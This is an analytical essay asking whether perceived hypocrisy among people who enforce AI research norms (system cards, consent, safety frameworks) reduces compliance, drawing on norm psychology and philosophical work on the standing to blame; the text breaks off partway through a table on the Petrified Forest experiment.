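# Does perceived hypocrisy among norm enforcers weaken compliance with AI research norms?

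## AI research norms and the people who enforce them

AI research norms are shared expectations about how people should do AI research and release what they build. Some governments now back a few of these norms with legal duties to disclose safety information. Researchers enforce most of the others themselves, by criticising offenders, refusing to work with them or damaging their reputations. People often respond that the critics break the same norms. The question is whether those who believe this comply less as a result.

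In July 2025, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". According to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, Barak had hesitated to post because OpenAI competes with xAI, and insisted that competition had nothing to do with his criticism. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI and Google had themselves released models before publishing the system cards. Publishing late is a smaller fault than not publishing. Still, an engineer at another company who followed the story learned both that skipping the system card brings public criticism and that the critic's own employer had been lax about system cards, and it is hard to say which lesson had the more lasting effect.

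### Norms, sanctions and enforcers

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines a behaviour as normative when a widespread and conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it or discourages the alternative. It uses "sanction" for any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. For AI research, the relevant sense of "informal sanction" is narrower: a penalty without legal force, such as public condemnation, refusal to collaborate or removal from a platform. An enforcer is anyone who imposes such a penalty, with or without an official role, which includes both a conference committee and Barak when he posted on X.

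Leibo and colleagues argue that a sanction need not have any direct effect on its target, because much of its effect is that other people learn from it what the group disapproves of. People who hear about a condemnation second-hand can adjust their conduct without ever having been at fault. Barak's criticism should therefore be judged only partly by what xAI did next, and also by how it affected the larger audience of everyone else who might one day release a model.

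That audience learns both what most others approve or disapprove of and what most others do. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, called the first injunctive norms and the second descriptive norms. They tested the difference on 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage. Each driver found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper, and there was no bin. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or littered it beforehand, and a hidden observer recorded whether the driver dropped the handbill. In the littered garage, 41 percent did, compared with 11 percent in the clean one.

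Drivers in both conditions presumably knew that people disapprove of littering, but they saw different evidence of what others did. Attention to that evidence mattered too. Half the time, an accomplice walked past and dropped a handbill in front of the driver, which drew the driver's eye to the floor. The gap between the garages then widened, with 54 percent of drivers littering in the littered garage and 6 percent in the clean one. In a follow-up at an amusement park, 18 percent of visitors littered on a spotless path, 10 percent on a path with a single handbill, and about 40 percent on the most littered paths. The drop from 18 to 10 percent was too small to rule out chance. If it is real, one conspicuous offender among people who mostly behave well can remind bystanders of the norm instead of weakening it.

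Compliance means doing what a norm requires, as the drivers who kept their handbills did. Approving of the norm or promising to follow it is not compliance. When an enforcer breaks the norm, the audience gets injunctive evidence for it from the enforcer's condemnation of violations and descriptive evidence against it from the enforcer's conduct.

### Four norms

When a company releases an AI model, other researchers, journalists and the programmers who build products on it expect the company to publish a system card with safety test results at the same time. Releasing a model with no card clearly breaks this norm. Publishing the card weeks late, or leaving out the tests for dangerous abilities, partly breaks it, and people disagree about how much that matters. The software developer Simon Willison seemed to treat a card as a basic expectation when he listed Grok 4's faults, writing that it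 "isn't even accompanied by a model card".

Many safety researchers expect anyone who trains a model likely to do harm to limit access to it, whether they are a large company or one person with a rented computer. The typical breach is to post the model where anybody can download it, which was one of the critics' objections to GPT-4chan, a 2022 model trained on posts from an abusive message board. This norm is the least settled of the four. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of 524 researchers who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences, found that a strong majority favoured reviewing work before publication. Yet *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, found that most wanted advanced models to be open-source. A researcher could hold both views by wanting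 a review and then an open release, and the later survey didn't define "open-source". But someone who releases a model openly may deny that a norm against it exists, in which case the critic's own record would matter little.

*Researchers should not experiment on people without their consent.* Universities and journals expect academics to follow this norm, and a review panel usually checks the plan before the work starts. Members of an online forum expect it of everyone, including companies and hobbyists whose projects no panel reviews. A researcher breaks the norm by, for instance, running a chatbot on a forum where users think it is a person. O'Donovan and colleagues followed the norm in their survey, which a panel at University College London cleared, and they analysed only the answers of people who had ticked a consent form. The norm has exceptions. Ethics panels sometimes allow covert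 observation of harmless behaviour in public, and Cialdini and colleagues had their observers hide from the drivers. An academic who condemns a hobbyist for a secret experiment can expect people to cite such cases in response.

*Keeping to one's own safety framework.* A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it will test for and what it will do when it finds them. The company's staff, outside safety researchers and any government that has accepted its pledges expect the company to follow it. Breaches include skipping a promised test, missing a deadline the company set for itself, and loosening the policy just before it would have blocked a release. Outsiders often cannot see these breaches. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) interviewed two research fellows, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, about the leading laboratories. They said that in many cases "internal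 safeguards have not been deployed". Public scorecards also have trouble checking whether companies follow their frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives OpenAI credit for advancing safety research because the company wrote a safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, but that credit does not cover whether the company follows it.

### What academics, hobbyists and firms can lose

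Academics depend on their peers to accept their papers and offer them jobs, so informal sanctions can do them real damage. This dependence also makes them careful about whom they criticise. *Abstracted Away* (2026), a study of AI research communities, describes how career aims steer people towards the dominant research agendas and how ideas about "prestigious" research suppress critique. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) relays a similar warning about the AI alignment community, where deference to status could "throttle paradigm-breaking ideas". A condemnation from a senior figure is thus likely to hurt a junior researcher a great deal, but a junior researcher may never write one about a senior figure.

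Hobbyists, who build or modify models outside any university or company job, have no referees to please and no employer who could receive complaints. But they can lose their audience and a place to host their work. Whoever runs the platform has the most power over them, with options that Leibo and colleagues describe as ranging from a polite request to a ban. Condemnation without removal might even help the hobbyist. Leibo and colleagues also observe that recommendation algorithms on social media promote outrage, so an angry thread by fifty professors could bring a video maker more viewers.

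Firms can lose customers and staff. Willison wrote that xAI would have to do a lot better if it expected developers to build on Grok, since its mistakes "do not build developer trust". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both Anthropic and OpenAI, an earlier employer, were "gambling with our lives". Weeks later David Robinson, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety systems team, also left. He complained that OpenAI kept warning about the dangers of its models and then trained and deployed them anyway, according to IT之家's *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story. In November staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were accusing management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report relayed by NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers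 warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). Firms do lose staff over the gap between what they profess and what they do, but it is much less clear whether these losses change the firms' conduct.

Suppose a well-known professor publicly condemns the release of a harmful model. If a doctoral student released it, the professor's friends may sit on the next hiring committee the student faces. A hobbyist can ignore the professor unless the hosting platform agrees, and a company can do so until its customers or engineers take up the complaint.

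Distrust of the enforcer also differs between groups. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States for the Pew Research Center. Sixty percent of those at colleges or universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. If that distrust extends to the companies' employees, a critic from OpenAI would initially be trusted less in a computer science department than at another firm.

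Rival firms also doubt each other. In December 2026, Shaya Zarkesh, who once led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, published an open letter to former colleagues. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh argued that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example may have little effect on rival laboratories without trust and cooperation. *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) reports the further charge that Anthropic's belief in its own unique trustworthiness has made cooperation harder. This is one former employee's judgement, but it describes a company whose example fails to persuade even where it keeps its standards. Critics can also be dismissed because of their suspected motives, which is a different objection from hypocrisy, since a person with a hidden motive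 can still keep every norm they preach. For example, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that a wave of social media accounts accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign.

### Four outcomes, and a missing study

Research on these matters measures four different things, and writers often slide from one to another.

McClain and colleagues measured trust in the enforcer by asking about confidence in companies. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2021 reported high trust in scientific and international organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries.

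Approving of the norm is different from complying with it, because a researcher can approve without giving anything up. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked about training data, 47 percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of those in industry said that companies should use only text and images whose creators had given explicit permission.

Stated intention is what people say they would do. Leibo and colleagues describe a study among the Turkana, herders in Kenya, in which participants heard stories about a warrior who had failed his raiding party. They were more willing to endorse sanctions, such as refusing to lend the man an animal, when he had fled than when he lacked skill, but they did not have to carry out the sanctions themselves. A company's nearest equivalent to a stated intention is a public pledge.

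Littering experiments measure behaviour by whether people drop a handbill. For companies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* comes closer to measuring behaviour than an opinion survey can, because it bases its scores on documents. OpenAI, for example, meets the criterion for describing prohibited uses of its models but not the one for describing appropriate uses.

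These outcomes can change independently. After the Grok 4 episode, an engineer at xAI could have thought less of Barak, still believed that models should come with system cards, told a survey team that the next model would have one, and then helped release it without one. Another engineer could have thought Barak was a hypocrite but published the card anyway because a large customer wanted it. Evidence that hypocrisy makes listeners trust critics less therefore does not by itself show that it reduces compliance.

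As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of how perceived hypocrisy changes AI researchers' compliance with any norm. Recent surveys are the closest evidence, but they don't address the question directly. The Pew survey measured confidence in companies and in government, not what experts do when a company that criticises others breaks its own rules. The headline findings in UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, concern risks, responsibilities, training data and the role of the public. Fewer than 1 percent of researchers in that survey gave an answer about the norms or direction of AI research when asked for their single biggest worry about AI. Only 7.6 percent of the researchers invited responded. Both teams drew their samples from people who write papers or speak at conferences,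 which leaves out most hobbyists, and both did their fieldwork in 2024, before Grok 4 and the resignations of 2026.

To test this directly, experimenters would tell a randomly chosen group of researchers that a critic had broken the norm in question, then compare what that group released with what the other researchers released. Without such a test, the evidence has to come from experiments with punishers who break the rule they enforce, the public's response to officials caught breaking their own regulations, the habits of scientists in older fields, and the record of condemnations in AI. Most of that evidence concerns people who are not AI researchers, and much of it measures trust or approval rather than compliance.

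## What makes an enforcer a hypocrite, and whether a hypocrite may condemn

People use "hypocrite" loosely, and much of the evidence on enforcers depends on what they mean by it. In the sense that matters for enforcement, a hypocrite condemns others for breaking a standard that they break themselves, and claims more virtue than they have by letting the audience believe they follow it.

Three hypothetical enforcers show how much this leaves out. Ana, an academic, once ran a chatbot on a support forum without telling the users. She later withdrew the resulting paper and published an apology, and she now condemns a hobbyist for running a chatbot the same way. Ben, an engineer at an AI company, argued internally for publishing system cards on release day, but was overruled. His employer's last card came out three weeks late, and Ben has just publicly criticised a rival company for publishing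 none. Carla reviews papers for a conference and recommends rejecting any whose authors experimented on people without consent, while secretly running such an experiment herself.

Carla is a hypocrite. Ana and Ben probably aren't, although plenty of people would call them that.

### What hypocrisy is not

Fritz and Miller (2018), in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, define a hypocrite as someone who has broken a norm and is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not herself, with no good reason for the difference. A mismatch between words and conduct is not enough to make someone a hypocrite. The philosophers Isserow and Klein point out that people change their views over time, and that they sometimes praise a diet for weeks and then eat the chocolate cake. Fritz and Miller reject two simpler definitions. Defining a hypocrite as anyone who blames others for a fault she shares would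 include an offender who feels remorse and blames herself just as much. Requiring that she has also failed to blame herself would still include a woman who was once rude to a colleague, has forgotten it, and has since become someone who would be ashamed if reminded.

Ana passes this test if her apology was sincere, but not if she apologised only because her university insisted and would run the chatbot again tomorrow. The order of events also helps her. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* describes an earlier experiment by Barden and colleagues, in which people saw more hypocrisy in someone who proclaimed a standard and then broke it than in someone who broke it first and proclaimed it later. Participants tended to think the person who broke it first had reformed.

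Weakness of will is harder to classify. Fritz and Miller imagine Nina, who believes that lying is wrong, keeps lying, and feels awful every time. They hold that she would not be a hypocrite if she blamed another liar, because she treats herself no better. Suppose Carla felt just as awful about her secret experiment. She would not meet Fritz and Miller's definition of a hypocrite, but researchers whose papers she rejects would still believe that she follows the rule. An audience can't see remorse that an enforcer keeps to herself, so for enforcement, concealment seems to matter more than remorse, and Carla still counts as a hypocrite if she hides her experiment.

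An enforcer with a double standard applies a norm strictly to some offenders and leniently to others who did the same. If Carla always obtained consent in her own work but approved her friends' papers without requiring it, she would have a double standard without being a hypocrite. Psychologists often use "double standard" more narrowly. *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, for instance, reserves it for people who judge themselves more gently than they judge others, and contrasts it with saying one thing and doing another.

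Self-interested criticism is also different from hypocrisy. Ben's employer gains if customers leave the rival, and would gain just as much if it had always published its own system cards on time. But people can easily confuse suspicions of self-interest with suspicions of hypocrisy when a critic works for a competitor with a patchy record, as Barak did when he criticised xAI.

### When the employer breaks the norm

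Ben's case depends on who broke the norm and who is speaking. People do call companies hypocritical, and *Consumer Response to Corporate Hypocrisy From the Perspective of Expectation Confirmation Theory* quotes a standard definition of corporate hypocrisy as the belief that a firm claims to be something it is not. If the official account of Ben's company had posted the criticism, the company would have condemned a fault close to its own. But Ben posted it under his own name, and he had no say over the release date. A chief executive who chose the date and then posted the same words would be much worse placed, because the company's breach would also be the executive's.

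The better complaint against Ben is complicity, meaning he helps produce what he condemns. Philosophers usually treat complicity as a separate objection. Yaure, in *Why does possessing standing to blame matter*, lists three common challenges to a critic: that the matter is none of the critic's business, that the critic is a hypocrite, and that the critic is complicit. The complicity charge against Ben is stronger if he trained the model and kept quiet about the missing card than if he objected in writing.

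Ben could still have a double standard. He has one if he blames the rival but excuses his employer for the same conduct. If he blames both but criticises only the rival in public, because he would otherwise lose his job, he is judging them by the same standard. Outsiders hear only his public criticism, so they will often suspect a double standard where there is none.

### What people call hypocritical

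Philosophers' definitions of hypocrisy need not match ordinary usage, and most of an enforcer's audience uses the word in the ordinary way. Alicke, Gordon and Rose (2013), in *Hypocrisy*, gave short stories to 959 psychology students at a university in the American Midwest and asked whether the person in each story was a hypocrite. A different group of about 107 students judged each version of a story. In four of the stories, someone who has not lived up to a standard urges it on others, and either admits the failure, doesn't mention it or lies about it.

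| Share of students who saw hypocrisy (Alicke and colleagues) | Admits it | Leaves it out | Lies about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent who drank and smoked cannabis at 17 forbids a son to do so | 57% | 54% | 69% |
| Woman who had premarital sex tells others it is wrong | 73% | 94% | 96% |
| Man who eats fast food tells others to eat only healthy food | 46% | 84% | 97% |
| Teacher who smokes tells students that smoking is unhealthy | 39% | 71% | 90% |

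Students were more likely to see hypocrisy when there was deception, but many saw it without any. More than half said that the parent who was frank about a youthful fault was a hypocrite. This suggests that people might see Ana as a hypocrite too, though the story didn't say that the parent was sorry. Students were least likely to call the smoking teacher a hypocrite, perhaps because he warned about health and didn't scold anyone.

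Participants were much more likely to call an offender a hypocrite if he looked down on other offenders. When a student in one story privately believed that cheating on tests was wrong but cheated anyway, 48 percent called him a hypocrite. The figure rose to 91 percent when he secretly looked down on other cheats, and to 97 percent when he berated a friend for cheating. Enforcers condemn people by definition, so an enforcer who breaks the rule falls near the top of this range.

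The students sometimes forgave weakness of will. Only 12 percent called an anti-drug campaigner a hypocrite when she took painkillers once for a severe back injury, compared with 92 percent when she took them regularly for pleasure. But 83 percent called a priest a hypocrite when he preached against adultery, resisted a parishioner for months, and then slept with her once. Alicke and colleagues suggest that people are strict when someone's social role requires them to follow the rule. Carla has such a role, as does a company's head of safety.

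Students were also more likely to see hypocrisy when the enforcer's own fault resembled the one condemned. When a parent forbade a daughter to get a tattoo, 75 percent of students considered the parent a hypocrite if the parent had a tattoo, 24 percent if the parent had piercings, and 14 percent if the parent smoked heavily. People could reasonably disagree about whether publishing a system card late is the same fault as publishing none or only a related one.

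All these figures come from students at a single university, who only answered yes or no about imaginary people. Alicke and colleagues also made dozens of comparisons without correcting for chance findings, so the smaller gaps deserve little weight. The increase for looking down on others is too large to be due to chance. In *What Makes Hypocrisy?*, Laurent and Clark similarly conclude that people see hypocrisy most strongly when someone publicly imposes an attitude on others in order to appear morally superior. In their experiments, a clash between attitude and behaviour also seemed more hypocritical than a clash between two attitudes or two behaviours. The effect of whether the misconduct itself was private or public was less clear, because it tended to reverse when the same participants judged several versions.

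Culture also affects how people react to someone who breaks a norm they preach. In *Hypocrisy and culture*, Effron, Markus and colleagues (2018) treat hypocrisy as one possible explanation for failing to practise what one preaches, namely that the person preached to look better than they were. They expected people to reach this explanation less readily in cultures that define the self by its roles and relationships. In their first study, 88 Americans and 65 Indians read about three employees who had done wrong, such as a journalist who copied two sentences from a book. Participants rated each employee before and after learning that the employee's job had included preaching against that fault. On a six-point scale, the Americans' average condemnation rose from 4.29 to 4.82. The Indians' fell from 4.69 to 4.31, possibly because they gave the employees credit for doing their jobs.

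The evidence for this difference is decent but uneven. A second study, with 378 people, found that Americans attributed more selfish motives to the preaching, but by itself it didn't reproduce the difference in condemnation. In a third, with 357 students, condemnation rose in all three countries when the misdeed contradicted the preaching, by 1.36 standard deviations in the United States, 0.83 in Japan and 0.61 in Indonesia. Effron and colleagues then asked 228 business students from 46 nations about their most recent managers. Students everywhere trusted a manager less when the manager's words and actions didn't match, and the link was strongest among those from individualistic countries. American colleagues may therefore judge an American head of safety who breaks a rule that the job requires them to promote more harshly than colleagues in Bangalore would.

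### Condemnation as a false signal

People dislike a hypocrite more than an offender who never condemned anybody, even though the hypocrite has at least said the right thing. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that condemning an act signals that one doesn't do it, and that people resent hypocrites for earning a good reputation with a false signal.

They tested the idea in five studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the first, in which 619 participants read about an athlete who took drugs, a student who cheated on a chemistry exam, an employee who missed a team deadline, and an unfaithful member of a hiking club. Depending on the version, either the character participants would later rate or somebody else condemned the offence. Condemning it made the character seem more trustworthy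 and likeable, but only when participants had no information about the character's own behaviour. In the second study, condemning an act improved a person's reputation more than saying that they don't do it.

In the third study, participants thought worse of a person who illegally downloaded music if that person had condemned downloading than if they had falsely denied doing it. The fourth study introduced "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act and admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the last study, the hypocrite admitted to a different, equally serious offence, which didn't help. If the theory is right, general humility will do little for Carla, and she has to admit to the secret experiment in particular.

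This need not conflict with the students who called an open smoker or a frank parent a hypocrite, because Alicke and colleagues asked whether the word applied, while Jordan and colleagues measured how people felt about the person. An audience could go on calling Ana a hypocrite and still think no worse of her for speaking up.

Admitting a fault is also different from relaxing the standard. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty*, which reports six studies with 3,545 participants, found that people who openly said it was sometimes acceptable to lie, and behaved accordingly, were judged more harshly than hypocrites who condemned all lying. If the result carries over, Ben's employer would do better to write "our card was late and it should not have been" than "a late card is sometimes fine", even though both are candid. This harsher judgment also gives enforcers an incentive to preach stricter rules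 than they intend to keep.

Jeffers and Schaefer (2025), in *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms*, use game theory to explain what a norm against hypocrisy might be for. Their example is a vegan organisation that wants to hire committed vegans and can't observe what applicants eat. If claiming to be vegan costs nothing, every applicant will claim it, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium. Now suppose that people censure anyone whom they catch preaching veganism and eating meat. In a simplified version of the model, let *b* be what the job is worth to a meat eater, *q* the chance of exposure and *k* the cost of the censure. Pretending pays only while

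*b* > *q* × *k*.

If the expected censure is larger than the benefit, meat eaters stop pretending and the claim again distinguishes the two kinds of applicant (a separating equilibrium). Heavy censure can deter pretenders even when exposure is unlikely. The model also explains why commentators who see nothing wrong with large houses or private jets attacked the environmental campaigner Al Gore for his lifestyle. They objected to the mismatch with his words.

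Hypocrisy is much easier to expose for some AI research norms than for others. Anyone can compare the date of a release with the date of its system card, so a company gains little by pretending to publish its cards on time. Outsiders can rarely check whether a company ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, so a company that skipped them can much more easily appear compliant by condemning others who skip theirs. This also makes honest condemnation harder to recognise.

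### The argument that hypocrites lose standing

Many philosophers hold that a hypocrite lacks standing, the moral entitlement to blame someone, even when that person deserves blame. In Fritz and Miller's example, two students, Jeff and Kate, both cheated on a law school entrance test. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she doesn't deny cheating but asks who he is to blame her.

G. A. Cohen's essay *Casting the First Stone* (2006) put this kind of retort at the centre of the debate. An accused person can deny the act, or admit it and offer a justification or excuse. Cohen drew attention to another option: the accused can instead dispute the critic's right to condemn the act, because the critic has done something similar or is involved in the act itself. Carla is open to the first retort, and Ben perhaps to the second.

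R. Jay Wallace (2010) tried to explain why the retort has force. As Fritz and Miller present his argument, everyone has an interest in being protected from moral criticism. People who blame an offender assume that the offender has forfeited this protection by flouting a moral standard. They therefore owe it to the offender to give up their own protection for offences of the same kind, which means examining their own conduct as critically. Hypocrites keep their protection and so treat their own interests as more important than the offender's. This violates the equality of persons, which makes it wrong for them to blame the offender.

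Fritz and Miller agree that equality is the key, but they think Wallace's explanation works best for blame that reaches its target. If Carla silently despises an author and never says so, it is hard to see which of the author's interests she has damaged. Their own argument avoids the problem by starting from her disposition:

1. A hypocrite about a norm is disposed to blame others for breaking it and not herself, with no good reason for the difference.
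2. Anyone with this disposition rejects, at least implicitly, the impartiality of morality where that norm is concerned.
3. If persons are equal, morality is impartial between them. Whoever rejects the impartiality therefore rejects the equality.
4. The equality of persons is what gives each person the right to blame, so the hypocrite rejects the ground of her own right.
5. Someone who rejects the ground of a right forfeits it, unless the right is inalienable.
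6. The hypocrite therefore forfeits the right to blame others for breaking that norm.

Carla loses her standing only on consent, so she can still blame a company for hiding its test results. She regains it as soon as she is as disposed to blame herself as she is to blame others, which Ana already is. By the same reasoning, the reviewer who excuses her friends loses standing because she too treats equals unequally. Fritz and Miller accept this consequence.

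The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Fritz and Miller support it with the example of a son who disowns his family and returns years later to demand his inheritance. But the son has ended the relationship his claim depended on, whereas Carla remains everyone's equal whatever her attitude. Fritz and Miller themselves insist that the right to blame rests on equality, not on anyone's recognition of it. They also state, with little argument, that the right is not inalienable. A sceptic could accept the first four steps and say that Carla still has the right but is abusing it.

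Philosophers who agree that hypocrites lack standing disagree about why. Fritz and Miller (2021) contrast their explanation with a rival one, that hypocrites don't take the norm seriously. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends the appeal to equality against three objections from that debate. *Let's See You Do Better* (2023) argues for a simpler rule, that you may criticise someone by a standard only if you meet it better than they do. This rule would let a company that publishes its cards three weeks late criticise one that never publishes them. On Fritz and Miller's account, even a small fault can make a critic a hypocrite, so they would first ask whether the late publisher is as ready to blame itself. They let weak-willed Nina blame another liar, but the simpler rule forbids it unless she lies less than that person does.

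### Replies from Bell and Dover

Macalester Bell (2013) denies that hypocrisy takes away a critic's right to blame. People can be mean, petty or arrogant when they blame, and nobody concludes that they had no right to do it. Bell sees no reason to treat hypocrisy differently. Fritz and Miller answer that an arrogant critic need not exempt herself from the norm, so only the hypocrite rejects the equality on which the right to blame depends. This answer is convincing only to someone who already accepts the fifth step of their argument.

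Second, Bell argues that hypocritical blame can still teach and motivate, since people can learn from corrupt critics as well as from pure ones. Fritz and Miller reply that she has confused the value of blame with the right to blame. Their reply seems correct, but it also concedes that a critic without standing may do some good. Experiments, rather than a theory of rights, would have to show whether listeners do learn from such a critic.

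She also warns that almost everyone has lied or cheated at some time, so a strict rule would leave only saints entitled to blame. Fritz and Miller's definition helps them here, because a past offence doesn't make someone a hypocrite unless the one-sided disposition is still there. The offences' recency, frequency and seriousness are only evidence about that disposition. Most critics therefore keep their standing to blame, but the charge of hypocrisy becomes weaker in public argument. Somebody who finds Ana's old paper can show that she once broke the norm, but would need to show much more to prove that she has lost her standing.

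Daniela Dover (2019), in *The Walk and the Talk*, rejects the common belief that people ought not to criticise others for wrongs they have committed themselves. She traces it partly to a habit of seeing criticism as a punishment or a lesson. In one of her cases, which Brunero recounts in *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements*, a governor named Harold hires prostitutes and wins votes by condemning men who do. What Harold should do depends on whether hiring prostitutes is wrong. If it is, he should stop hiring them, and telling him to stop condemning it would be bad advice. If it isn't, he should stop condemning it, but not because he does it himself. Dover thinks Harold's real fault is insincerity.

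In another case, Harriet criticises her friend Dave for neglecting her while she was depressed, although she had recently neglected him in the same way. Dover holds that Harriet owes Dave both amends and an honest account of her complaint. Failing to make amends shouldn't forbid her from giving that account. *Hufflepuff Cynicism on Hypocrisy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the related worry that a norm against hypocrisy prevents people who are still trying to improve from talking about better ways of acting.

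Brunero replies that Dover has misread the rule against hypocrisy. Brunero takes "practise what you preach" to forbid the combination of preaching and not practising. One can comply by either practising or ceasing to preach, and other moral rules determine which. If preaching something instead created a duty to practise it, a grumpy writer who scolds a friend for taking a break would acquire a duty not to take breaks, which is absurd. On Brunero's reading, the rule against hypocrisy forbids Carla only from both rejecting such papers and running such experiments, and the norm of consent requires her to give up the experiment.

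This answers much of Dover's attack on the rule, though Brunero leaves open that hypocrisy may be wrong because of insincerity in one case and complacency in another. Dover's view of criticism also fits some enforcers better than others. It fits Harriet, who is trying to repair a friendship. But Carla's recommendation can keep an author's paper from being published, and a platform's decision can remove a hobbyist's work altogether. These are penalties, so treating them as penalties is much less of a mistake than treating Harriet's criticism as one.

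### What a hypocrite may still say

If the argument about standing succeeds, Carla shouldn't keep blaming authors as she does now. She could keep quiet, or she could admit what she has done and hold herself to the same rule before blaming others. But Fritz and Miller treat standing as one consideration among several, and allow that blame without standing may be appropriate when silence would have terrible consequences. *A Duty Not to Remain Silent* adds that refusing to blame can also be hypocritical, and that people involved in a matter may have a duty to blame, at least when someone asks them to. If a reviewer knows of an abusive experiment but says nothing because of her own record, her silence protects only her and the offender.

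Carla can also do much of her job without blaming anyone. Fritz and Miller understand blame as a belief that someone did wrong together with an attitude such as resentment or indignation. A reviewer expresses no such attitude by writing that a paper reports no consent procedure and that the conference requires one. Carla could still state those two facts if she lost standing, though the conference might well want another reviewer once it learned about her experiment.

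Her hypocrisy also wouldn't make her accusation false. Thinking that it does is the tu quoque (Latin for "you too") fallacy. In its simplest form, someone argues that an act is acceptable because the critic does it too. If Carla says that an author deceived forum users, the evidence is in the author's records, and Carla's own experiment has no bearing on it. The author owed the users an honest explanation before anyone reviewed the paper and still owes them one.

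"You do it too" isn't always a fallacy. When Kate challenged Jeff, she was disputing his right to blame her, not claiming that cheating is fine, and his own cheating was relevant to that right. Yaure thinks such challenges can also help both sides better understand the alleged wrong. If an author asks Carla why her own study should be exempt, for example, she has to explain what she thinks consent is for.

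The critic's conduct can also be evidence about the norm. Brian Carey (2024, listed on PhilArchive) argues that hypocrites can distort other people's view of what morality requires by misrepresenting how demanding an obligation is. Someone who finds out about Carla's experiment may reasonably suspect that getting consent is harder than she has been telling authors. That would be a reason to make the procedure easier or openly allow exceptions, but it wouldn't show that the people on the forum had agreed to take part.

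An accusation of hypocrisy often serves to end a conversation. O'Brien and Whelan observe in *Hypocrisy in Politics* that people use it to deny the accused any standing to speak. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* hypothesizes that people are most likely to point out someone's inconsistency when that person's message threatens them and they want to reject it. An accusation made for that reason can still be accurate. But if a company answers a complaint about its missing system card by listing the critic's late ones, it still hasn't explained why it published no card.

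Carla's colleagues could put the accusation to better use by holding her to her own rule. *The ethics of diplomatic criticism* notes that a government that hypocritically condemns another asserts a norm that others can then use against it. Her colleagues could likewise quote the reports in which she insisted on consent, since each one states the rule she is breaking.

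## How an enforcer's inconsistency could change what others do

Suppose Dev, a doctoral student, wants to run a chatbot on a support forum. Asking the users for consent would take him weeks of work. He knows that Carla rejected a friend's paper for skipping this step, and then he hears about her secret experiment. There are several reasons this might make him less willing to ask for consent, and each would need a different remedy. If Dev now thinks everybody skips consent, someone could show him that most people don't. If he thinks nobody will listen to Carla any more, the conference could appoint another reviewer.

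### A simple model

Suppose a researcher complies with a norm when

*p* × *a* × *S* + *k* × *n* + *m* ≥ *c*.

The burden of complying is *c*, which for Dev is the number of weeks that getting consent would take. Each term on the left is also measured in weeks, as the amount of work he would give up for the reason that term represents. The chance that someone condemns him for a violation is *p*, the share of the audience that heeds the condemnation is *a*, and *S* is what he would lose if everyone heeded it. The product of these three is his expected loss from the sanction. The share of his peers who he thinks comply is *n*, and *k* is how strongly their example pulls him. The last term, *m*, is his felt obligation, which is what he would give up for the norm even if nobody else followed it and nobody would find out.

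Nobody has tested this formula on AI researchers. The closest framework that has been tested comes from *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), which used 14,034 online participants. It explains rule-following by respect for rules, outside incentives, expectations about other people, and concern for others. Participants moved a circle across a screen while their earnings fell, and the instructions said that the rule was to wait at a red light until it turned green. Waiting cost them about half their earnings, and crossing on red hurt nobody. Even so, 58 percent of those who had first answered questions about the payoffs waited.

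Sanctions increased compliance only when they were likely. In a later experiment, 55 percent of people waited at the light in the basic task, and 61 percent did when jumping it cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10 percent chance of losing all the money for jumping the light barely changed the figure, to 62 percent, but a 90 percent chance raised it to 78 percent. If people are already rarely condemned for breaking an AI research norm, a critic's loss of credibility may not matter much, because the threat of condemnation wasn't making many people comply.

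### The norm looks widely broken

Carla's experiment shows Dev that at least one person in his field skips consent, and he may guess that others do too. This lowers *n*. *Managing social norms for persuasive impact* (Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues, 2006) tested what happens when a message advertises violations. Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park were stealing more than a ton of fossil wood a month, and the park had put up signs lamenting the thefts. On weekends over five weeks, the researchers placed 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, put one of four signs at the entrance, and counted how many pieces were gone after two hours. The experiment covered 2,655 visitors.

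| Message on the sign | Share of the placed wood stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% |
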